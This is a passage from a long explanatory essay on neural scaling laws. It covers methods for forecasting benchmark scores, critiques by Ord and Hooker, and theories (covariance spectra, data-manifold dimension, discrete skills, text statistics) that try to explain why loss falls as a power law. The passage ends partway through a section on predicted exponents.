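Later work has already cut the errors. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, blame the two-stage method itself, because a small error in the predicted loss can grow when the second curve turns it into a score. They leave the loss out and fit accuracy directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α differ from one benchmark to the next. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and α is 0.2. Ten times the compute raises its score to 65 percent, and a hundred times raises it to 76 percent. The team fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, but by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

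*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 other training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicts the scores for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the logistic curves were given the true future loss. The network also correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves.

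Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, start with solutions written by an expert, usually a stronger model. They record how highly the model under test rates each next token as it reads a solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still rate the crucial step highly once it has read what comes before. They use these ratings from the first 80,000 of 1.4 million training steps to forecast the final scores of one 7-billion-parameter model.

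| Work | Basis of the forecast | How far ahead | Average error, in points | Average error of loss-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Training compute alone | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Earlier scores and the probability of each token | The last 80 percent of a run | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Patel and colleagues | Expert solutions | About 18 times the compute | 2.4 | 5.9 |

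(The Apple figure in the table comes from a separate comparison of methods, which is why it is lower than 2.0. The three works also average their errors differently, so the rows are better read across than down.)

So scores are more predictable than the 39 percent suggests, at least over these distances. But most of the tests are multiple-choice, the largest model has 17 billion parameters, and the forecasts in the table all concern pretraining. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how well a model with reasoning training would do on a long programming job.

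Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, whatever their size, architecture or tokenizer. It may still be hard to know beforehand which abilities come with a given loss.

One of Patel's results seems to contradict this. Across 18 reasoning models, the ranking by loss on web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by test scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. A combination of measures taken from the expert solutions reached 0.81. But the 18 models came from six families, which differed in their training data and later training. Loss seems to be a good measure of ability only among models that share their training data.

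### Ord's scaling paradox

Even where lower loss does bring ability, it may cost too much. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, makes this case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 for compute. If the loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), multiplying compute by m multiplies the loss by m^(−0.050). To halve the loss, we need

m^(−0.050) = 1/2, so m = 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20 = 1,048,576

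Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. In Kaplan's graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent. The loss falls faster with the other inputs, but halving it would still take roughly 1,500 times the tokens or 9,000 times the parameters, if nothing else limited the model.

Ord points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew as the twentieth power of the quality of the result. He argues that better algorithms don't change this, because they reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve by the same factor and leave the exponent unchanged. He calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Progress per year has still been impressive, though progress per dollar has not, because developers were increasing compute about fourfold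 a year and saving another factor of three through better algorithms. Together these multiply effective compute by about twelve each year, so a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years.

The calculation is right for Kaplan's law but a poor guide to what a developer faces now. Kaplan's equation has no irreducible loss, and this omission mattered little at losses of 6 or 3. Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, and the irreducible loss is somewhere between 1.69 and 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss. Halving the reducible part takes about 50 times the compute with the refitted constants and about 90 times with Hoffmann's.

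That is still a large increase in compute, and Ord's point about diminishing returns holds even with the smaller number. But developers have made increases like this before. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3.

Ord doesn't conclude that the companies were foolish. When they discovered the laws, they had a lot of room to spend more, and they stood to gain a technology that might do more than half of all human work. A model's revenue could also rise much faster than its measured quality. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 37 percent of such jobs, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time completes 90 percent. A customer might pay far more for the second model.

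### How much can a small drop in loss matter?

Defenders of scaling often answer that later reductions in loss matter more than early ones. A model first learns the easy regularities of text, such as common words and grammar. The remaining loss has more to do with facts and reasoning, so a small further drop could mean a large gain in ability.

A small drop in average loss can include a large improvement on a few tokens. With Hoffmann's constants, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.072. If the improvement were spread evenly, the probability of a correct token would rise from 10 percent to 10.7 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. If it all fell on one token in twenty, the loss on those tokens would drop by 1.44, and the probability of a correct token among them would rise from 10 percent to 42 percent.

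History gives the argument some support. By Kaplan's law, 70 times the compute cuts the loss by only 19 percent, yet people saw a clear leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, though not all of them saw it immediately. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that people first scoffed at GPT-3 as a huge waste of computing for moderate gains on benchmarks. That sounds a lot like the reception of GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.5's reputation won't necessarily recover as GPT-3's did.

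The direct evidence on tokens is mixed. When Patel and colleagues could use only one measure to rank reasoning models, they most often chose how frequently a model's top guess matched the expert's on rare tokens. This fits the idea that a few difficult tokens carry much of the information about ability. But when they used tiny models to choose training text for larger ones, the best measure gave more weight to common tokens. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, individual token probabilities accounted for only about a tenth of the improvement over logistic curves. Most of the improvement came from the more flexible model and the record of past scores, and adding the average loss to that record brought no further improvement.

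So the average does hide useful information, which is a good reason not to dismiss a small drop in loss. But these experiments don't show that late improvements fall mainly on the tokens that matter, and a developer could pay for a lower loss that consists mostly of better guesses at boilerplate. We can't predict from this argument how much ability the next drop will bring.

### Hooker's case against size

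Sara Hooker goes further and doubts that size is a reliable route to performance at all. She used to head Cohere Labs and earlier worked at Google DeepMind, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she examined rules that single out AI models by their training compute and asked whether bigger is always better. Her 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast.

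The main evidence is that some small models beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, including training on instructions and on human preferences, letting a model write out its reasoning, giving it documents to consult, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Dubach also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss, and that many published fits use too few models to provide much statistical support.

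The leaderboard comparisons are good evidence against judging a model by its parameter count, but weaker evidence against scaling laws, which don't imply that more parameters are enough. Chinchilla beat Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and the same compute, as Hoffmann's formula predicts. The formula also applies to a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Its predicted loss is 1.95 with Hoffmann's constants and 2.02 with the refit, compared with 1.99 and 2.00 for Gopher. With enough text, then, the small model should roughly match one 35 times its size, though training it would take about one and a half times Gopher's compute.

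This helps to explain BLOOM, which dates from 2022, when developers still trained very large models on little text. It doesn't explain Falcon 180B, which was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens. Falcon should have the lower loss under either set of constants, so Llama-3 8B's lead must come from something outside the formula, most likely better training text and better later training. Hooker has a point here, because a developer with a fixed budget may gain more from such improvements than from extra compute. But some of the success of small models depends on the money spent on large ones, because distillation needs a large model to learn from. Meta trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's predictions, and a company that stopped building large models would eventually run short of models to distill from.

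Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested Hooker's claim on about 7,000 open models. They estimated the scores that models near the top, at the 98th percentile, reach after all their later training, rather than the average score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated score on hard competition mathematics rose from 3 percent to 94 percent over the period. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends largely on knowledge, it rose only from 15 percent to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear lead. On both tests, the fitted advantage of larger models grew over the period.

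Compute also remained a useful guide to what developers could achieve. Before post-training, larger models quite often scored below smaller ones, but the best scores after post-training rose much more steadily with compute. The curves fitted to these best scores were meant to have 98 percent of models below them. On four of the six tests, the share of models released in the following months that fell below the earlier curve was within two percentage points of that target. Mathematics was the main exception, because the best scores kept rising above the earlier curve. Most of that rise came from models with a lot of pretraining compute, which suggests that models that excel at mathematics with few parameters have often used a lot of compute.

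Hooker is therefore right that small models can now do things that recently required much larger ones, and that size alone is a bad predictor of ability across different developers and years. But the results on the knowledge tests contradict the stronger conclusion that extra scale no longer improves models much.

### What a critic may infer when the loss is on trend

If a new model disappoints its users even though its loss matched the formula's prediction, the scaling law hasn't failed. A critic can still say that the law never predicted useful abilities, and that anyone who sold it as a guarantee of them went beyond the evidence. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate the claim that error falls as a power of compute from the claim that new abilities appear as it falls. An experiment could refute the first claim, but the second leaves open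 which abilities will appear and when, so no disappointing model can refute it and it gives investors nothing to rely on.

The critic may also conclude that the gain was not worth the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws this lesson from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew although its technical improvement was in line with the scaling laws, but the lesson concerns one product at 2025 prices.

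To show that lower loss no longer brings greater ability, a critic would need a series of comparable models whose scores stay flat while their loss keeps falling, not just one unpopular release. None of the studies here reports that pattern across tasks in general. A defender who points to a loss that follows the predicted trend must also show that it was measured on text relevant to the ability in question. OpenAI's staff preferred to measure GPT-4.5 on the company's own code, and on CoQA, measuring loss on code instead of web text reversed which training text looked better.

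## How could the structure of data produce a scaling law?

A curve fitted to past training runs does not explain why the next run should stay on it. In a March 2025 essay, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued that the law comes mainly from the data, so any sufficiently flexible network will show it if trained on enough natural text, images or video. The essay was not a reply to Howard's post, which came out five months later, and it concerns only the loss. Millidge said he was fairly unsure of the argument and had not made it rigorous.

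### Strong patterns first

The argument depends on sorting the patterns in a dataset by strength. A photograph can be written as a list of pixel brightnesses. Across a large collection of photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, and the covariance matrix records how closely each pair of pixels varies together. A standard calculation splits this variation into uncorrelated patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the variation it explains. The covariance spectrum is the list of these eigenvalues, largest first. In photographs, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues are broad differences of light and dark, and those with the smallest are fine texture. The same calculation can be applied to text once the tokens have been turned into lists of numbers.

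According to Millidge, natural data contain a few strong patterns and ever more weak ones, with strength falling as a power law from the strongest pattern to the weakest. He compares such data to a fractal, which shows new detail however closely one looks. In his account, a network works on all the patterns at once during training but learns each at a speed proportional to its strength. When training ends, it has learned the stronger patterns but not the weaker ones. A larger network learns every pattern faster, so it learns more of them in the same time. Training for longer on fresh text also lets a network learn more patterns. Each new pattern is weaker than the last and lowers the loss by less, so the returns diminish.

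Millidge thinks the data determine the general shape of the curve, while its constants depend on both the data and the network's architecture, or design. Mixtures of experts scale better than the standard transformer, and older designs such as the LSTM scale worse. A network that cannot represent the patterns in the data may scale worse than a power law. In a later essay, he adds that the training objective, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the engineering must also be good enough, and that this is why researchers took so long to discover scaling.

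These concessions are reasonable, but they make the claim harder to refute. If a large run falls short of the curve, a defender can blame the network or a bug, much as Howard can always say that a problem the model failed to solve lay outside the training data.

### From the spectrum to the power law

Number the patterns from strongest to weakest, and suppose that learning pattern i lowers the loss by i^−(1+s), in some suitable unit. The positive number s sets how fast the patterns weaken. With s = 0.3, the first pattern contributes 1, the tenth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.0025. Once a model has learned the first k patterns, its reducible loss is the sum of all the contributions it is still missing:

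R(k) = (k+1)^−(1+s) + (k+2)^−(1+s) + (k+3)^−(1+s) + …

For large k, this sum is close to the area under the curve x^−(1+s) from k onwards:

R(k) ≈ ∫ₖ^∞ x^−(1+s) dx = k^−s / s

So the reducible loss is a power law in the number of patterns learned, with exponent s. Learning ten times as many patterns multiplies this loss by 10^−s. For s = 0.3 that is 0.50, so going from 100 patterns to 1,000 halves the reducible loss, and so does going from a million to ten million. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses the same sum for linear models. It prints the constant as s where the integral gives 1/s, but this error does not affect the exponent.

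The result depends on the spectrum being a power law. Suppose instead that it falls exponentially, with each pattern 1 percent weaker than the one before. The share of the reducible loss that remains after k patterns is then 0.99^k:

| Patterns learned | Loss remaining, power-law spectrum (s = 0.3) | Loss remaining, exponential spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 90% |
| 100 | 21% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.004% |
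| 10,000 | 5% | practically none |

In the exponential case, the model has learned most of what there is to learn after about a hundred patterns. On logarithmic axes, the curve starts nearly flat and then falls steeply. The power law has no such point, and each tenfold increase in the number of patterns removes about the same share of what is left to learn.

Millidge assumes that a network ten times as large learns ten times as many patterns. The exponent for model size is then s, and 0.3 is close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann's team fitted. Millidge infers the tenfold rule from the power law in measured losses, but a power law doesn't require it. If the number of patterns grew only as the square root of the model's size, the loss would still follow a power law, with exponent s/2. Architecture could therefore change the exponent as well as the height of the curve, and nobody can calculate the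 exponent from the spectrum without knowing how the number of learned patterns grows with model size.

Training time has its own exponent. If pattern i takes time proportional to i^(1+s) to learn, then after T steps the model has learned roughly T^(1/(1+s)) patterns, and its reducible loss falls as T^(−s/(1+s)). For s = 0.3 the exponent is 0.23, so training ten times as long cuts the reducible loss by 41 percent.

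An exponential spectrum rules out a power law in the number of patterns learned, but not in training time. When the patterns weaken exponentially, the time needed to learn them grows exponentially, so the loss falls roughly as 1/T, where T is training time. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, which is much steeper than the data exponents that Kaplan and Hoffmann measured. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) also describes a small model whose loss follows a power law in training time without any power law in its data.

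### Do natural data have such a spectrum?

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the spectra of CIFAR-10, whose training set contains 50,000 small colour photographs, and WikiText, a selection of good Wikipedia articles. They used the language model GPT-2 to convert each WikiText token into 768 numbers. From about the tenth pattern onwards, both spectra followed an approximate power law over a few orders of magnitude. Neither had a gap that might separate signal from noise, and a larger sample extended the power law. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, also found that uncorrelated random numbers behave very differently.

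An undated blog post, *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?*, calculates how the eigenvalues of a finite sample should be distributed if the underlying spectrum were a power law, which allows a stricter comparison than judging the ranked list by eye. The raw CIFAR-10 photographs fitted very badly, and their ranked eigenvalues fell off more like the exponential case in the table. The fit improved greatly after the author mixed the pixels with random weights and set negative results to zero, as a layer of a neural network does. Maloney and colleagues had already found that such a layer lengthens the power-law stretch, which a purely linear layer cannot do. At least for these photographs, a clean power law appears only after some processing of the kind a network performs.

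The evidence on text has a more serious weakness. In both works, each data point is a single token, so the spectrum describes which tokens occur and how GPT-2 or some other scheme encodes them. It doesn't capture word order or context, which a language model has to use. These measurements are compatible with Millidge's premise, but they are far from establishing it for the patterns that matter in predicting text.

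Maloney and colleagues then built an artificial case they could solve exactly. They generated data with a power-law spectrum, passed them through fixed random features, and trained only the final layer. The loss fell as a power law in the number of features and in the amount of data, levelling off when either became the bottleneck. Data without structure gave no scaling law. The law also broke down once the model or the training set became larger than the number of patterns in the data's source.

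This result makes Millidge's mechanism credible, but it also weakens the case for seeing scaling laws as a sign of intelligence. The features in the solved model are random and never improve, yet the loss still falls as a scaling law predicts. A smooth loss curve alone is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned useful concepts.

### What the proof covers

The claim about learning order has been proved only for linear networks. In these, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so the whole network can do no more than a single layer could. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations that describe how such a network learns by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. The time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength,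 apart from a slowly varying logarithmic factor, so a pattern a tenth as strong takes about ten times as long. Progress on each pattern follows an S-shaped curve, with a long wait, a quick rise and a plateau.

Saxe and colleagues assume inputs that have been rescaled so that every input pattern varies equally, which makes the covariance spectrum flat. The strength of a pattern in their theorem is then its correlation with the right answer, whereas in Millidge's argument it is how much of the variation in the inputs the pattern accounts for. The theorem therefore supports the claim that networks learn the most predictive patterns first. In simple linear regression, which has only one layer, the eigenvalues of the input covariance do set the learning speed, as Millidge's argument requires. But ranking patterns by variation can give a different order from ranking them by predictive value, because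 a pattern can account for much of the variation in a text and be of little help in predicting the next token.

The claim is a conjecture for real language models, and Millidge presents it as one. Saxe and colleagues found that a small nonlinear network learned one task much as a linear one did, but they expected the similarity to depend on the problem.

The most direct test so far is *Spectral Reach* (2026), by Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues. They trained Llama 2-style language models of several sizes on simple stories, and trained other models to predict the next pixel in small pictures. At each moment in training, they measured which patterns were reducing the loss, using a score that was near 1 when the model was learning from strong patterns and near 0 when it was learning from weak ones. The score fell throughout training, and larger models reached both lower scores and lower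 losses.

This is what we would expect from Millidge's account, but these patterns differ from the ones in his argument. They come from the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much adjusting the network to fit one example changes its output on another. The kernel depends on both the network and the data, and it changes as the network learns. Nikolaou and colleagues also found that learning stalled when they froze a network's internal representations, whereas a network free to change them could amplify weak signals and keep improving. So the patterns that a real network works through depend partly on the network itself.

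Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) finds that random features inherit the exponent of the data, but it lists the learning algorithm, the difficulty of the target and feature learning as other influences on scaling. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites an experiment in which the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of mice to images kept a power-law spectrum even after the experimenters removed the images' spatial correlations. A power law inside a biological or artificial network therefore need not be copied from its input.

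### Millidge's revision

In August 2026 Millidge revised the argument. He now says that the power-law spectrum is necessary for a scaling law but not sufficient, because data can have this spectrum and still contain very little to learn.

His example begins with a result about Zipf's law, the rule that the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) finds that nouns, verbs and other parts of speech don't follow the rule on their own. It emerges when they are combined, because each has its own typical range of frequencies and together they cover a wide one. A mixture can therefore follow a power law even if none of its components does.

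A dataset could mix the records of many biased coins, where one lands heads every time, another one time in ten, another one time in a hundred, and so on. The mixture contains events of every degree of rarity, and its frequencies can look like Zipf's law. But the only thing to learn about each coin is one number, its bias. Once a model has estimated these numbers, the remaining loss is irreducible because the flips are otherwise random, so even a model a thousand times larger would do no better.

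For scaling to continue, then, predictive information (whatever in the data helps predict what comes next) has to be spread across many scales. Millidge illustrates this with a tree. The branches near the root are a few broad distinctions, such as the language or subject of a text. Each one splits into finer distinctions, which split again. There are many more fine distinctions than broad ones, but each fine one matters less often. Millidge's condition is that each level of the tree, taken as a whole, should carry about as much predictive information as the level above it.

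A short calculation shows why this gives a power law. Suppose every branch splits into b new ones, and each level carries r times as much information in total as the level above. Level m has b^m features, which share an amount of information proportional to r^m. A model that has learned everything down to level m knows roughly b^m features and still lacks an amount proportional to r^m. Written in terms of the number of features, k, the missing part is proportional to k^−s, with

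s = ln(1/r) / ln(b)

If every split has ten branches and r is one half, s is 0.30, as in the earlier example. With two branches, r has to be 0.81 to give the same exponent. If r is 1, s is zero and an endless tree would contain infinite information, so Millidge requires r to be slightly below 1.

The formula suggests a small correction to his account, since any constant ratio below 1 gives a power law, and a ratio close to 1 only makes it shallow. With two branches and a ratio of one tenth, s would be 3.3, and a model would have almost nothing left to learn after a few levels. If the ratio were above 1, nearly all the information would lie in details too fine for any model to reach, and the data would look like noise. Between these extremes, the ratio mainly needs to stay constant from level to level, because the scaling curve would bend if it drifted.

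Millidge argues that the ratio should be near 1 because parents divide their information among their children, but he hasn't measured it in text. He adds that only a world with a ratio near 1 rewards general learning, so we should not be surprised to find ourselves in one. That may be true, but we can't infer from it whether the ratio holds at the levels that the next generation of models will reach. The blog post on natural spectra reports ripples around the power law, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The blogger speculates that a structure with distinct levels, such as a tree, could produce them.

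Mixing data sources also matters in the revision. A chemistry textbook, pictures of dogs, a podcast and a piece of fan fiction each have some structure at several scales, and knowing one hardly helps with the others. Combining such sources can supply more patterns than any of them has alone, provided that each adds something new to predict. A second copy of the textbook adds tokens but no new patterns. Some of the mixture can be trivial or pure noise, which changes the constants but not the underlying power law. Millidge thinks this is why scaling laws first appeared in huge, barely curated collections of text. It also follows that people can move useful patterns up the list by choosing different data.

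The revised argument is better than the original because it ties the loss to what a model can predict rather than to how much the data vary. But it is harder to test. A covariance spectrum is easy to compute, whereas measuring how much predictive information lies at each level of a real corpus would take a model that had already learned that information.

### An older theory: the dimension of the data

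Sharma and Kaplan (2020) looked for the source of scaling laws in the data before Millidge did. Their paper, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed a geometric explanation in the same year that Jared Kaplan and his colleagues published the original laws. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but most of the differences between such photographs come from a much smaller set of quantities, such as the pose and the lighting. The number of these quantities is the intrinsic dimension, d, and the surface on which the data lie is the data manifold.

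Suppose a network divides this surface into small cells and makes a simple prediction in each. With cells of width w, it needs about w^−d of them, and the number of cells it can afford is proportional to its parameters, N. If the prediction is a straight-line approximation within each cell, the error is proportional to w², and the loss, which for small errors grows as the square of the error, is proportional to w⁴. Substituting N for w gives

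L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the width of the cells cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth but takes 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. When d is high, the loss therefore falls slowly as parameters are added, and it can keep falling over a very wide range of model sizes.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled. It fitted those results well, along with those from a simple image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but when Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension inside a small GPT-2 model, they got 90 or more. Their theory allows this, because 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, and data with a simple structure can scale faster. But this makes the prediction weak, since any larger exponent would also be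 consistent with it. They also admit that the method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens they measured a dimension of only about 7, and concluded that one number may not describe text well.

Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to cover dataset size and connected it to the spectrum. For sufficiently smooth functions on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as a power law whose exponent depends on d, and typically exactly that fast. A lower dimension gives a steeper spectrum and a steeper scaling law, so the geometric and spectral theories describe the same mechanism, at least for linear models. However, the predicted relation between exponent and dimension was less clear on standard image datasets than in the artificial tests.

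The geometric theory could also explain why architecture matters little. Kaplan's team found that LSTMs and transformers scale similarly over a wide range, with losses that differ by a constant factor. If both architectures learn a surface of the same dimension, they should have the same exponent.

### Another older theory: discrete skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced smooth surfaces with a list of separate skills, called quanta, such as recalling a certain fact or continuing a numbered list. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the k-th skill is useful with frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), a form of Zipf's law, then the loss remaining after the network has learned the first k skills is the same sum as before, and it falls as k^−s.

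*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* tests whether this can happen, using an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to say whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of digits was odd or even, and some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned to solve individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. The theory is attractive partly because it explains how new abilities can appear suddenly in a model whose loss falls predictably.

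The test on real text is much weaker. Across six models from Pythia, a public series of language models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 as size increased. A seventh, larger model was off the trend, and the team left it out of the fit. Under the theory, the frequencies of the skills must then fall with an exponent of 1.083. To estimate those frequencies, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same parameters. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24.

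Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures, 1.24 and 1.083, agree within the error. But the scaling exponent is each figure minus 1, so the comparison is really between 0.24 and 0.083. Ten times the parameters would remove 42 percent of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.24, but only 17 percent with 0.083. The measurement is too imprecise to distinguish between these cases, so we can learn little about scaling from it.

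The theory also predicts too small an exponent for data. A rare skill takes longer to learn in proportion to its rarity, so if the exponent for parameters is s, the exponent for data should be s/(1+s), which is always smaller. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies 0.071 for data, but Kaplan measured 0.095. The refit of Hoffmann's formula gives 0.348 for parameters, which implies 0.26 for data, but its exponent for data is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It offers a variant in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, and the two exponents are equal. Millidge's first version has the same problem as the original theory because it also makes learning time inversely proportional to strength.

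Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. In their own data, predictions of most tokens improved gradually, at several model sizes. They also treat skills as independent, although some obviously build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later studies in which networks learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so frequency alone does not determine the order in which skills are learned.

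Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, combines the geometric theory and the theory of skills. He treats possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points at random when the same rule works for both. At a critical density of links, the points form clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts like one of Michaud's skills. With more links, one giant cluster dominates, and Sharma and Kaplan's geometric theory applies. Brill points out that the earlier theories assume a power law in the data without explaining it. In his model, it emerges from random linking. But the model gives the skills an exponent of 1, far steeper than anything measured for language, and he leaves open how to convert his measure of model size into parameters.

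### In what sense is the structure objective?

Defenders of scaling often say that the law reflects an objective structure in the data, which could mean a property of the text alone. Word counts are close to such a property, because everyone who counts a book's words the same way gets the same answer. But the covariance spectrum of a text depends on how researchers split the text into tokens and which numbers they assign to those tokens, so two researchers can get different spectra from the same book.

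The structure of data could also mean a property of the text together with a prediction task. Sharma and Kaplan define their data manifold as a feature of "both the dataset and the task", and Millidge's revision also takes the task into account. A model that only has to label words as nouns or verbs soon runs out of useful patterns in a corpus, while one that has to predict every next token can use almost all of them. But when Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image collection into broader groups, their networks' performance changed while the exponent for data stayed the same. Adding noise to the images of a similar collection changed the exponent strongly. The exact task may therefore matter less than the inputs, at least for classifying pictures.

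On the most ambitious interpretation, the structure belongs to the world that the text describes. Brill writes that real tasks have a structure "rooted in the real, outside world", and Millidge argues that reality is hierarchical and far more complex than any network. If they are right, a model that had learned all the patterns in written text could find more of the same structure in video or laboratory data. But people write a great deal about celebrities and very little about most molecules, so even a faithful model of text would rank the world's patterns by how often people mention them. The world also doesn't seem to have a single exponent. Sharma and Kaplan cite exponents of about 0.5 for image classification and 0.076 for language, though these come from different tasks as well as different data.

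The second meaning has the best support, and it is enough for Millidge's main claim. If it holds, laboratories that train flexible networks to predict the next token of similar text should find similar curves, whatever they believe about scaling. But the structure is objective only once people have chosen which text to collect and what the model should predict.

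## Can the exponents be calculated from the text itself?

The theories discussed so far explain why a scaling law could arise, but researchers still have to measure its exponent from trained models. If the law reflects the structure of the data, they should be able to measure some statistics of a text, calculate how fast the loss will fall as a model sees more of it, and only then train models to check. This is the hardest test the data view has faced, because few of the many mechanisms that produce a power law also produce the right exponent.

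Two recent papers attempt the calculation. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measured properties of a text and compares the prediction with real training runs. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025), published two months earlier, presents a chain of theorems that starts from word counts.

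### Two properties of a text

The first property is how much context helps. Imagine an ideal predictor that sees only the last n tokens. Its average loss is the conditional entropy H(n), the lowest loss anyone could reach with that much context. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that H(n) approaches the irreducible loss E as a power law:

H(n) − E ∝ n^−γ

If γ is large, the last few tokens contain nearly all the useful information. If it is small, distant tokens keep adding a little.

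The second property is how strongly tokens at a distance are related. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, one can count how often the second appears n positions after the first and subtract the frequency expected by chance. The results fill a large table, and the size of the strongest pattern in it (its largest singular value) serves as the correlation C(n), which also falls with distance:

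C(n) ∝ n^−β

The amount of training text, D, comes in through sampling noise. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to D^−1/2. A model can start to use tokens n positions back only when the real correlation exceeds this noise, so n^−β has to be larger than about D^−1/2. The furthest distance at which this holds is the model's prediction horizon:

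n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within the horizon and nothing beyond it, its loss is about H(n*). Substituting the horizon into the first formula gives

L − E ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent for data is therefore γ/(2β). On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185. With ten times as much text, the horizon becomes 3.7 times as long, which lowers the reducible loss by 35 percent. Halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much text.

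The formula assumes that a model makes good use of the tokens within its horizon. More data lets a model see further back, but the model also has to learn what to do with the tokens it can already see. Suppose the loss from using them badly falls as D^−δ. The slower of the two processes then determines the exponent, which is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Only γ/(2β) is a property of the text, so the text determines the exponent only for networks that learn fast enough to make δ the larger of the two. The team expects δ to be too small in shallow networks and in models that only count word sequences, so the formula should fail for them. For a GPT-2-style network trained on TinyStories, they estimated δ separately for each context length up to 12 tokens, and it was larger than γ/(2β) every time.

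### Predicted and measured exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories and the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. They trained GPT-2-style networks on samples of different sizes from both, and a small version of Meta's Llama on TinyStories. The GPT-2-style networks had 98 million to 600 million parameters, and the team checked at each sample size whether a larger one would do better. They also tuned the training settings and let each network go over its sample many times. These steps were meant to make the amount of text the only limit on the loss, because the formula covers only that case.

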